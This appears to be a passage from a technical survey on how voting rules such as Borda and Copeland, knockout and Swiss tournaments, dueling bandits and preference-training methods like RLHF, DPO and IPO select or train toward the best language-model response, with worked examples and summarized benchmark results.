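*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system from the University of Amsterdam that uses a rule close to Copeland's. The system generates eight translations of each text, and a language model compares every pair in both orders. A translation gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and the system selects the translation with the highest total.

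They describe the rule as Copeland's method, but on these data it is also Borda's. If each comparison returns only a win, loss or tie, ranking by average result is the same as ranking by wins minus losses. The system departs from Copeland only when a translation wins in one order and ties in the other. Copeland would count that pair as a full victory, while this system gives it half the credit of winning in both orders. The two rules differ more when the judge gives probabilities, as the preference model of Hosseini and colleagues does, because one victory can then be at 0.55 and another at 0.90.

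Wu and colleagues tested the rule on about 200 texts in each of two language pairs. For each text they took eight translations, mostly by different systems, that people had already scored. They compared the vote with standard quality metrics that score one translation at a time.

| | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human scores: vote | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| Rank correlation with human scores: best metric | 5.2 | 8.6 |
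| Picked the best translation: vote | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| Picked the best translation: best metric | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The figures for the vote come from Gemini 3.5 Flash without extended reasoning, the judge in the final system. A random pick would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The vote ranks translations much better in both languages, but its advantage in picking the best one is clear only for Russian, because the 2-point difference for Chinese is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The vote also relies on a large general-purpose model, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from comparing in pairs. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse as a judge, and about half its verdicts on the Chinese texts changed with the order of the translations.

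In the final system, the eight translations are not independent draws, because each one after the first is an attempt to improve the one before. A translation's average result therefore measures how well it does against a series of drafts, not against a fresh translation.

### Grouping answers that agree

In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) applied several rules to the same pairwise judgments of solutions to competition maths problems. On solutions by weaker models, average accuracy in choosing the correct answer was 54.0 percent with Copeland, 55.2 percent with a Bradley–Terry fit and 61.9 percent with a variant of Borda. On one set of problems with solutions from all models, Copeland's accuracy fell from 84.1 to 68.3 percent as the sample grew from a tenth to half of the solutions, while the Borda variant's accuracy stayed at 94.3 percent.

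The Borda variant also groups solutions by their final answer, gives each group equal weight, and apparently adds the judge's separate score for each solution. With grouping, a wrong answer that the model gives fifty times counts as one opponent instead of fifty, so the Borda score no longer estimates the win rate against the base policy. Grouping makes sense for maths, where the aim is to find the correct answer and an answer's frequency among the samples is only a clue, but open-ended responses have no final answer to group by.

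## Best-of-n when comparisons are limited

A system can avoid most of the 2,016 comparisons among 64 responses by running a tournament or by using early results to decide which pairs to compare next. Either shortcut can change which response wins, because skipping most pairs makes the Borda and Copeland scores inexact.

### Tournament formats

A tournament consists of matches between two responses, each decided by one or more duels (votes). In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out. In double elimination, a response drops out after its second defeat. A Swiss tournament runs a fixed number of rounds without eliminating any responses, pairs responses with similar records, and returns the one with the best record. A round-robin matches every pair of responses.

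| Format | Matches for 8 responses | Matches for 64 responses | Successive rounds for 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 63 | 3 |
| Swiss | 12 | 192 | 3 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 126–127 | 6–7 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 2,016 | 1 |

The last column matters for speed because a round-robin can send all its comparisons to the judge at once, while the other formats must finish one round before setting up the next.

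### One vote or many

In the four-response example, A beats B, C and D with probability 0.55 each, B beats C and D with probability 0.90 each, and C and D are evenly matched. Suppose we run a knockout tournament among the four, with a random draw and one vote per match.

A has to win two matches, each with probability 0.55 whoever the opponent is, so it wins the tournament with probability 0.55², or about 30 percent. B's chances depend on the draw:

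- One time in three, B meets A first. It wins that match with probability 0.45 and the final against C or D with probability 0.90, which makes 0.405.
- Otherwise B meets C or D first and wins with probability 0.90. Its opponent in the final is A with probability 0.55 and the remaining weak response with probability 0.45, so it wins the final with probability 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.6525. The product is 0.587.

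On average B wins about 53 percent of the time. The knockout therefore returns the Borda winner much more often than the Condorcet winner. The result changes if several independent votes decide each match by majority:

| Votes per match | A wins | B wins | C or D wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| 23 | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| 101 | 71% | 24% | 4% |
| 501 | 98% | 2% | under 1% |

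With one vote per match, a response that wins 90 percent of duels also wins 90 percent of matches. Taking the majority of many votes makes a response with any margin in its favor nearly certain to win, which matches the Condorcet and Copeland definitions, where any margin counts as a full win. A few extra votes per match help B, because they make its wins over C and D nearly certain but barely improve A's chances. A overtakes B at 23 votes per match, and with enough votes it almost always wins.

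The same choice arises in a round-robin. Averaging all the individual votes estimates the Borda score, whereas taking a majority for each pair and then counting wins estimates the Copeland score.

When there is no Condorcet winner, extra votes make the result of a knockout depend on the draw. In the three-response cycle, the draw gives one response a bye to the final. With one vote per match, A wins 47 percent of the time, C 35 percent and B 17 percent, the same order as their Borda scores. With many votes, the response with the bye always wins, because the match between the other two eliminates the only one that beats it. Each response then wins a third of the time, and the judge's preferences have no influence on the result.

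### Two algorithms with guarantees

In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) study a knockout tournament and a "league" for problems whose solutions are either correct or incorrect. Both start by sampling N solutions from a model.

The knockout pairs the solutions at random and decides each match by a majority of K votes. It needs two assumptions. The model must produce a correct solution with some probability p above zero, and the judge must prefer the correct solution with probability at least q, which is above one half, in *every*, pair with one correct and one incorrect solution. The chance of returning an incorrect solution is then at most

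(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(q − 1/2)²)

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct solution. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct one loses a match in the bracket. With p = 0.2 and N = 64, the first term is negligible. Reducing the second to 5 percent takes about 27 votes per match if q is 0.8, and about 240 if q is 0.6.

Chen and colleagues also prove that adding solutions is enough by itself, even with one vote per match. If a share x of the solutions in one round is correct, the share in the next round is at least

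x + (2q − 1) · x(1 − x)

Starting from 20 percent, six rounds bring this to 92 percent if q is 0.8, but only to 44 percent if q is 0.6.

The league has each solution duel K random opponents from the pool and returns the one with the highest average win rate. It assumes that some correct solutions have a higher average win rate against solutions sampled from the model than any incorrect solution does. The judge can be wrong about particular pairs as long as this assumption holds.

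The league thus looks for a Borda winner, with the base policy as the opponent distribution. The knockout assumes that each correct solution beats every incorrect one in a majority of comparisons, which means the set of correct solutions contains the top cycle. If all correct solutions are identical, they act as a single Condorcet winner.

Neither assumption implies the other. In one example from Chen and colleagues, only A is correct. The model produces A and B 20 percent of the time each and C 60 percent of the time. A beats both others with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.9. The average win rates are 0.58 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.40 for C, so a large league returns B, which is wrong. The knockout's assumption holds, but with one vote per match its guarantee takes effect slowly:

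| Solutions in the knockout | Returns A (correct) | Returns B | Returns C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 8 | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| 64 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

Early rounds contain many copies of C, and B is best at beating those. Once C has almost disappeared, most matches are between A and B, and A wins more of them. Enlarging the pool, like adding votes, therefore shifts a knockout's result from the Borda winner towards the Condorcet winner. But A would need a pool of about 260,000 solutions to win 90 percent of the time, so adding votes is the better way to get the Condorcet winner.

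In a second example, A is again the only correct solution, but it beats B with probability only 0.4. It beats C with probability 0.9, and B and C tie. A has the highest average, so the league selects it. In a knockout with many votes, A loses as soon as it meets B.

The league's guarantee also requires too many comparisons to be practical. If the gap between the averages is 0.2, as in this second example, limiting the chance of error to 5 percent requires about 2,500 solutions with 2,500 opponents each. In experiments with 16 solutions, accuracy stopped improving once each solution had faced four or five opponents.

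Those experiments used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with two open models generating and judging solutions. The knockout raised accuracy from 45 percent with a single solution to 55 percent with 64. With eight solutions, it beat a majority vote over the final answers of 64 solutions. The league reached 53 percent with 16 solutions. Neither method was consistently better when given the same solutions. But with four votes per pair, the knockout needed 60 comparisons for 16 solutions, while the league, run as a full round-robin, needed 480.

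### Judging one aspect at a time

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, run a knockout among eight responses, with five language-model judges deciding each match. Each judge compares the two responses on one aspect, such as logical soundness, domain knowledge or calculation mistakes. It sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, a coin toss decides its vote. It may also abstain. The response with more votes advances. At ten calls per match, the knockout needs 70 calls, and a full round-robin would need 280.

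They compared this method with three others on the same eight responses: returning the most common answer, returning the response that a reward model scores highest, and having the same five judges approve or reject each response on its own. The table gives accuracy with GPT-5.2 generating the responses and the smaller GPT-5 mini judging them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard academic questions, and the chess task asks for a legal destination square for a move.

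| Method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal chess move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% |
| Approval by five judges | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Knockout with five judges | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

The knockout was best in 14 of 15 combinations of generating model and task. Its lead over approval voting in the table is larger than sampling error on every task except HMMT, which has only 93 problems. Approval voting uses the same judges and aspects as the knockout, so the lead is good evidence that comparing responses side by side helps.

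Users can also add their own aspect and give it extra weight. A conciseness judge with three times the normal weight shortened the chosen AIME solutions by 13 to 16 percent with little loss of accuracy. Adding an aspect changes the preferences used in the tournament but not the rule for picking a winner.

Guan and Du report that the judges' preferences were transitive in 89 to 98 percent of triples, depending on the aspect and the model. In a pool of eight, that leaves an average of one to six non-transitive triples. These rates don't show how many pools have a Condorcet winner, because they describe individual judges, while all five vote to decide each match.

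### What a knockout misses

For the 300 chess problems, Guan and Du also ran all 28 matches and returned the Copeland winner. Comparing this with the knockout shows what is lost by skipping 21 of the matches.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 57.33% | 0% |
| Knockout, 7 matches | 70.00% | 56% |
| Swiss, 12 matches | 70.33% | 57% |
| Double elimination, 14–15 matches | 72.33% | 66% |
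| Copeland, 28 matches | 75.67% | 81% |
| Any of the eight correct | 80.00% | 100% |

They conclude that a knockout captures most of the signal in the full set of comparisons. This is true in that the knockout achieves 69 percent of Copeland's improvement with a quarter of the matches. But the last row shows the most that any selection method could achieve, and the knockout gains 56 percent of that possible improvement while Copeland gains 81 percent. Among problems for which the pool contains a correct response, the knockout fails on 30 and Copeland on 13. Five random draws of the bracket gave between 68.67 and 71.33 percent, so an unlucky draw does not explain the difference.

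Guan and Du also argue that a correct response is unlikely to be eliminated early, because it wins 87.9 percent of its matches against incorrect ones. However, if only one of the eight responses is correct, it has to win three matches in a row to be selected. If the match results are independent, the chance of that is 0.879³, or about 68 percent. In a round-robin, it can lose once and still usually finish first.

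Whether 21 more matches are worth 17 more solved problems depends on the price of a judge call. This comparison covers one task, one generating model, and a fairly reliable judge. On a second chess task, finding the best move for White, the knockout scored slightly higher than double elimination with GPT-5.2 and slightly lower with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Choosing pairs from earlier results

A knockout tournament uses earlier results only to drop losers. Other methods keep every response as a candidate and use the remaining comparisons where the ranking is least certain.

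Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, have the generating model rate two solutions side by side from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the win counts in proportion to the difference. A 10 against a 1 counts nine times as much as a 6 against a 5. Each solution's score is its weighted share of wins. The method spends its comparisons in two phases:

1. It pairs solutions at random, then adds matches for those that have had too few, against opponents with similar scores.
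2. It sorts the solutions by score and compares close neighbours, preferably pairs that have not met before. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

The second phase pairs solutions with similar current scores, as a Swiss tournament does, because under a Bradley–Terry model a duel between solutions of similar strength is the most informative. The resulting score differs from both Borda and Copeland scores. Strong solutions mostly face other strong ones, unlike in a Borda average, and lopsided wins count even more than they do in Borda.

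With 16 solutions and 48 of the 120 possible comparisons, the method solved 76.3 percent of 131 recent programming problems, compared with 72.5 percent with randomly chosen pairs. The difference is five problems, so it is plausible but uncertain that choosing pairs carefully helps. Comparing solutions had a clearer advantage over rating them one at a time. On 300 real software bugs with eight candidate fixes each, Singh and colleagues resolved 33.3 percent with pairwise comparisons, 28.3 percent with separate ratings and 26.3 percent by taking the first candidate.

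*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares randomly chosen pairs of programs and uses a Bradley–Terry model to adjust for differences in their opponents' strength. In each round, a judge compares each of 20 programs with four random opponents, and the fitted scores give more credit for beating a strong program than a weak one. The system discards the bottom quarter, keeps the top quarter unchanged, and also has the language model rewrite the top three quarters using the judge's criticisms. After three rounds, the judge compares each program with ten random opponents, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

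The results separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. On the 64 hardest problems, a random program from the first pool was correct 11 percent of the time and the top-scoring program 23 percent. In the final pool, the figures were 36 and 50 percent. Selection therefore added 12 points in the first pool and 14 in the final one, while rewriting raised the accuracy of a random program by 25 points. On all 192 problems, selection from the first pool raised accuracy from 61 to 72 percent. That pool contained a correct program for 83 percent of the problems, so selection achieved half of the possible improvement with 40 of the 190 possible comparisons.

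Zhou and colleagues credit the denser final round with a gain from 42 to 50 percent on the hardest problems. But the programs had also been rewritten again by then, so the extra comparisons may account for only part of the gain.

### Allocation can change the winner

If every pair is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses in the same order as their Borda scores, given enough duels. A method that concentrates its duels on the leading responses can reach a different result from the same preferences.

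In the four-response example, suppose A and B duel each other w times as often as either of them duels C or D. When w is 1, the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. As w grows, B's narrow defeats by A make up more of the data. At w = 7 the fitted scores of A and B are equal, and above that A ranks first. The model can't reproduce all the margins in this example, so it fits the most frequently compared pairs best. An adaptive method that keeps comparing the two leaders therefore moves from the Borda winner to the Condorcet winner, even though nobody has chosen to change the definition of the winner.

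*Duel-Evolve* adapts Double Thompson Sampling to an expanding pool of responses. It draws a random score for each response from a fitted Bradley–Terry model and compares the responses with the highest draws. It stops comparing responses that are clearly behind, and it shows the language model some of the best responses so that it can write new ones.

With a small open model, accuracy on a set of multiple-choice maths problems rose from 57 to 90 percent in ten rounds and eventually to 94 percent, more than 20 points above the next best method. On programming problems, a larger model reached 37.4 percent, over 12 points above the other methods that improve their answers in rounds. These figures don't show how much Thompson sampling itself contributed, because they combine the effects of better selection and new responses, and the experiments did not include a version with random pairs.

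*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* does make that comparison, with prompts as the arms. It uses Double Thompson Sampling to look for the Copeland winner among 50 prompts. The table gives the quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the leading prompt's answers on two of the four question-answering tasks.

| Way of choosing pairs | Description, round 5 | Description, round 15 | Location, round 5 | Location, round 15 |
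|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.52 | 4.61 | 4.32 | 4.45 |
| RMED | 4.47 | 4.57 | 4.29 | 4.42 |
| RUCB | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.26 | 4.39 |
| Random | 4.40 | 4.48 | 4.20 | 4.33 |

On three of the four tasks, five rounds of Double Thompson Sampling did about as well as fifteen rounds of random pairs, though the differences are small. RMED's stronger theoretical guarantee is for long runs, and these runs are short. The paper suggests that algorithms such as RUCB and RMED use too many duels on nearly tied prompts. It also suggests that with a noisy judge and few rounds, the best prompt may be closer to the one that wins most often overall than to a clear Condorcet winner. On a separate set of 16 reasoning tasks, the full method, which also writes new prompts, had the highest accuracy on 13.

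### When the judge repeats its mistakes

The guarantees for dueling bandits assume that each duel is a fresh, independent draw. This is reasonable if a different person judges each duel, but a language model may return the same verdict every time it sees the same two responses, especially at a temperature near zero, where it nearly always chooses its most probable output. Zhou and colleagues run their judge at a temperature of zero, and Chen and colleagues use 0.1.

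If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, repeating the comparison makes a learner too confident. Under the confidence interval that Yue and colleagues use, twelve identical results are enough to declare a winner with a 5 percent tolerated chance of error, even though the last eleven add no information.

Suppose one of eight responses is correct, and the judge prefers it to an incorrect one 80 percent of the time. With one vote per match, the correct response wins a three-round knockout with probability 0.8³, or 51 percent. Five independent votes per match raise this to 84 percent. But if the judge is wrong about a fifth of the pairs and repeats its error each time, extra votes leave the probability at 51 percent. If the judge's votes vary but favor the wrong response in some pair more than half the time, extra votes make the wrong result in that pair more likely.

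A bandit algorithm's guarantee still holds for the judge's preference matrix, but it no longer covers whether the winner under that matrix is also the best response. If the verdict on each pair never varies, every entry is 0 or 1 (apart from ties), so the Borda and Copeland winners are the same and the algorithm can find them with very few duels.

Experiments suggest that repetition is a problem. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when the same model cast more than two votes per match. Two votes are just enough to show the judge the pair of responses in both orders. Guan and Du replaced their five aspects with a general question about which solution is better, and asked it either once or five times per match. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2's responses.

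| Votes in each match | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal chess move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question, once | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| General question, five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Five aspects, once each | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

Asking the same question five times added between 0.7 and 3.2 points, and asking five different questions added between 4 and 13 more. Different questions probably lead to more varied mistakes. Some of the aspect questions may also be better than the general one. Guan and Du could have tested this by asking the best of them five times.

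Comparing a response with more opponents can also help, as long as the judge's mistakes about different pairs are unrelated, because a vote on a new pair then gives more information than another vote on the same pair. This may partly explain why the full round-robin did better than the knockout on the chess problems.

Some judging errors affect every pair in the same way. If a judge always prefers a confident tone, for example, a confident wrong answer beats all its opponents, and every format selects it. Methods that also rewrite responses can make this worse, since each round copies what the judge liked in the last. *Duel-Evolve* acknowledges that its method will amplify such biases. When Zhou and colleagues tried their system on 82 HLE questions, accuracy fell from 58.5 to 54.3 percent after two rounds of rewriting. It rose in mathematics, physics and biology but fell by 25 points in the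 humanities and social sciences, a category that is harder to judge and had only eight questions.

Duels between prompts are less prone to repeated errors, because each duel can use the prompts' answers to a different question. A weak judge can still mislead the search. On a geometry task with 20 prompts, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* found the best prompt by the fourth round with a perfect judge, but with a Llama model as judge, the leading prompt stayed between sixth and eighth best. When two prompts gave different answers, the Llama judge picked the correct one 59 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using Claude as the judge led to better prompts.

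## Online training on a single reward

Unlike best-of-n, which picks one of a model's responses, training changes how likely the model is to give each response. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to pairwise comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption, and then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The first step implicitly defines the best response as the Borda winner, because with enough data the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores.

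### Why a fitted reward follows the Borda score

Take one prompt with K responses, and suppose that labellers compare every pair equally often. Let r_i be the reward of response i, and write σ for the logistic function. With unlimited data, fitting the reward means minimizing the sum, over all pairs, of

−P(i, j) · log σ(r_i − r_j) − P(j, i) · log σ(r_j − r_i)

The result follows in three steps:

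1. The derivative of this expression with respect to r_i is σ(r_i − r_j) − P(i, j), the predicted probability that i beats j minus the true one.
2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero over all j ≠ i. The sum of i's predicted probabilities therefore equals the sum of its true ones, which is (K − 1) · Borda(i).
3. Add one half to both sides, for a duel between i and itself. The predicted side is now f(r_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all K responses. The function f is the same for every response and always increasing, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

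Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for RLHF. They assume that each response can have any reward, and they add a small penalty on large rewards so that a minimum always exists. The equation in step 2 is much older. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces it to Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it. All four assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the three steps above do not require.

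In the four-response example, the fitted rewards are 1.34 for B, 0.65 for A and 0 for C and D.

| Duel | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| A beats C or D | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| B beats C or D | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate but mispredicts every one of these duels. It gives B a two-in-three chance of beating A, although A wins 55 percent of their duels. More data would not help, because the model was already fitted to the values for unlimited data.

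The result changes if the developer replaces each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's labels as noise, and that the reward then follows the Copeland rule. In the example, this reward ranks A first. Collecting only one label per pair also makes every recorded win rate 0 or 1, but A would then win all three of its comparisons only 17 percent of the time.

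The proof also covers cases where some responses are sampled more often than others, as long as the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. The reward then ranks responses by their win rate against that distribution, counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win. The source of the training responses therefore also determines the opponents in the Borda average.

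### Two ways to skip the reward model

The second step of RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original, or reference, model. For each response y, the best new probability π(y) is proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. If the four responses start out equally likely, β = 1 gives B a probability of 49 percent, A 25 percent, and C and D 13 percent each. With β = 0.1, the model returns B 99.9 percent of the time.

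Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) solves this formula for the reward of y, which gives β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a constant. It then puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this removes the errors of a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry approximation. If the language model can represent any set of probabilities, DPO has the same solution as RLHF on the same comparisons, and B gains the most.

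Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as the probability of beating a response from some fixed policy μ, minus τ times the KL divergence. The solution is proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(win rate of y against μ / τ)

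In the version of IPO that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, μ is the reference model, so IPO rewards a response for how often it beats new samples from that model. The Borda score estimates the same win rate in best-of-n.

IPO can also train on comparisons directly. Write h(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). If y beat z in a comparison, the loss is

(h(y) − h(z) − 1/(2τ))²

The target for h(i) − h(j) is 1/(2τ) when i wins a duel against j and −1/(2τ) when j wins, so its average over many duels is (P(i, j) − 1/2)/τ. When both responses are drawn independently from μ, the least-squares fit sets each h(i) to the average of these targets over i's opponents, plus a constant. That average is i's win rate against μ minus one half, all divided by τ.

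DPO and IPO therefore rank responses in the same order when the responses face the same opponents, but they differ in how far they move the model. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one always wins. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so DPO pushes the loser's probability towards zero whatever the value of β. IPO with τ = 0.5 stops when the winner's probability reaches 73 percent. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes DPO's behaviour as overfitting at the expense of the KL term. This matters in practice because when a pair has only one label, one response has won every recorded comparison.

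Azar and colleagues derive both methods from one objective, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. The objective applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to each win probability before averaging over opponents. The identity function gives IPO. The log-odds function gives DPO's solution if the Bradley–Terry model holds. A step function that equals one for any majority and zero otherwise would give the share of opponents beaten, which is a Copeland score weighted by μ.

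### When the opponents change during training

In online training, the opponents come from the model itself, so they change as it improves. In the four-response example, let a and b be the shares of A and B among the model's samples, and let s be the combined share of C and D. The win rates against a fresh sample are:

- A: 0.50a + 0.55b + 0.55s
- B: 0.45a + 0.50b + 0.90s

B's lead is 0.35s − 0.05(a + b). Since a + b = 1 − s, this equals

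0.40s − 0.05

which is positive only if s is above 0.125. B is the target as long as C and D make up more than 12.5 percent of the samples, and below that the target is A. How the remaining samples divide between A and B makes no difference.

Training itself pushes C and D below the threshold, because they lose to the other two. The table shows a model that starts with equal probabilities and applies IPO's formula with τ = 0.2 in every round, using the current model as both the reference and the opponent.

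| Rounds completed | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C and D | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 24.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 67.6% | 6.7% | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 69.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 40.4% | 59.5% | 0.1% | 53.0% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 29.7% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 45.2% |

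B gains quickly while there are weak responses to beat. Once they are nearly gone, B's narrow losses to A decide the outcome, and the model moves from B, the Borda winner of the original pool, to A, the Condorcet winner, even though the labellers' preferences have not changed. Someone who stopped training after three rounds would conclude that the method favours B.

Two common design choices can prevent the switch from B to A. A developer who fits the reward once, on samples from the original model, keeps B as the target however long training lasts. A penalty for moving away from the original model, instead of the latest one, keeps some probability on C and D. In this example, if the penalty strength τ is greater than about 0.116, their share settles above 12.5 percent and B stays ahead. A weaker penalty lets A overtake B. The strength of the KL penalty, which developers usually set to keep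 training stable, can therefore determine which definition of the best response applies.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a general result that underlies the table, which is that IPO on online comparisons is equivalent to using self-play to look for the equilibrium of a game.

### Near-copies in the training data

A reward that depends on the mix of opponents also depends on how many near-copies of each response the data contain. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of one response barely changes the reward of any response. This is stricter than requiring the winner to stay the same. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense, even when the data give the exact win probability for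 every pair.

One way to limit the effect of near-copies is to give less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and its weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In one illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. After a near-copy of the third is added, it and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. If preferences change smoothly across the space, adding near-copies has little effect on the weighted fit.

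The weighted reward still ranks responses by average win rate, but each distinct kind of response is weighted by the space it occupies. In the three-response cycle, suppose A occupies a third of the space, B another third, and all the copies of C together the remaining third. The averages are then 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B, however many copies there are. The standard fit would rank B first once there were five copies of C.

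Procaccia and colleagues also tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets. The researchers built the datasets to show the problem, so the test does not measure how often it occurs in practice.

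The repair depends on which texts are close together in the chosen space, and someone has to decide how far the space extends. The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but a typical training response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has more comparisons.

### Choosing which responses to compare

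In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu and colleagues treat online training as a contextual dueling bandit whose formal goal is a von Neumann winner over policies. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, which reduces the goal to finding the highest-reward response for each prompt.

Their method, SEA, is a form of Thompson sampling. Exact Thompson sampling would require a probability distribution over reward functions and a search through every possible text, so SEA approximates both. It trains several reward models, whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the reward still is, and considers only a limited set of responses sampled from the current language model. Each round goes as follows:

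1. Pick one of the reward models at random, and take the sampled response that it scores highest.
2. In a live service, choose the second response in the same way with another random reward model, repeating the draw until the two responses differ. Users then see two responses that both look good.
3. When paid annotators do the labelling, instead choose the response whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain across the reward models. It may be a poor response, but the label will be informative.
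4. Train the reward models on the new label. Train the language model on a mixture of real labels and labels that the reward models generate.

The experiments used summarization models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as training on randomly sampled pairs to reach the same win rates. The live-service rule produced the best responses during training, while the annotator rule led to a better final model, as expected from the difference between regret and identification. In most of these tests, the judge was a reward model that always preferred the higher-scoring response. Its preferences formed a strict order, apart from ties, so the Condorcet and Borda winners could not differ. Results were more variable in a further test with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

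The choice of prompts matters as well. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) select the prompt for which some pair of responses differs most from the comparisons already collected. They take the response with the highest estimated reward as the first of the pair, and choose the second by an optimistic estimate or by Thompson sampling. They prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. But an earlier result they cite shows that picking prompts at random can leave a loss that never disappears. Their experiments used synthetic preferences and so do not show how much labelling the method would save with a real language model.

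### Nearly certain comparisons

A comparison reveals little about rewards when its outcome is almost certain. Reward gaps of 6 and 8 correspond to win probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.9997, and telling them apart takes roughly 150 times as many duels as telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 2. Researchers call this saturation. It appears in regret bounds as a constant κ, the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the possible reward gaps. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) notes that κ is above 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5. Many earlier bounds multiply κ by √T.

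Two 2026 methods remove κ from the part of the bound that grows as √T, and both allow very general reward functions. The first, SI-CDB, from *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* by Zhang, Li and colleagues, takes the response with the highest estimated reward and pairs it with another that scores well but whose gap to the first is still uncertain. When both responses are close to the best, the gap between them is small and the logistic curve is steep, so their duels are informative. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why a learner should control the regret of both responses even if users see only one.

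For rewards between −B and B that depend linearly on d features, their regret bound is about

d√(BT) + d²B²κ²

The first term is much smaller than the older κd√T, but the second is about 1.2 trillion with ten features and B = 5. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound is therefore lower than the old one only after some 30 trillion rounds. The result advances the theory of very long runs, but it does not show whether SI-CDB also learns faster over realistic ones.

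Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both responses at once. Their algorithm, GINOP, maximizes the sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero when a response faces itself, which encourages comparisons between different responses early on. The bound again has a separate term containing κ. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct observations of reward.

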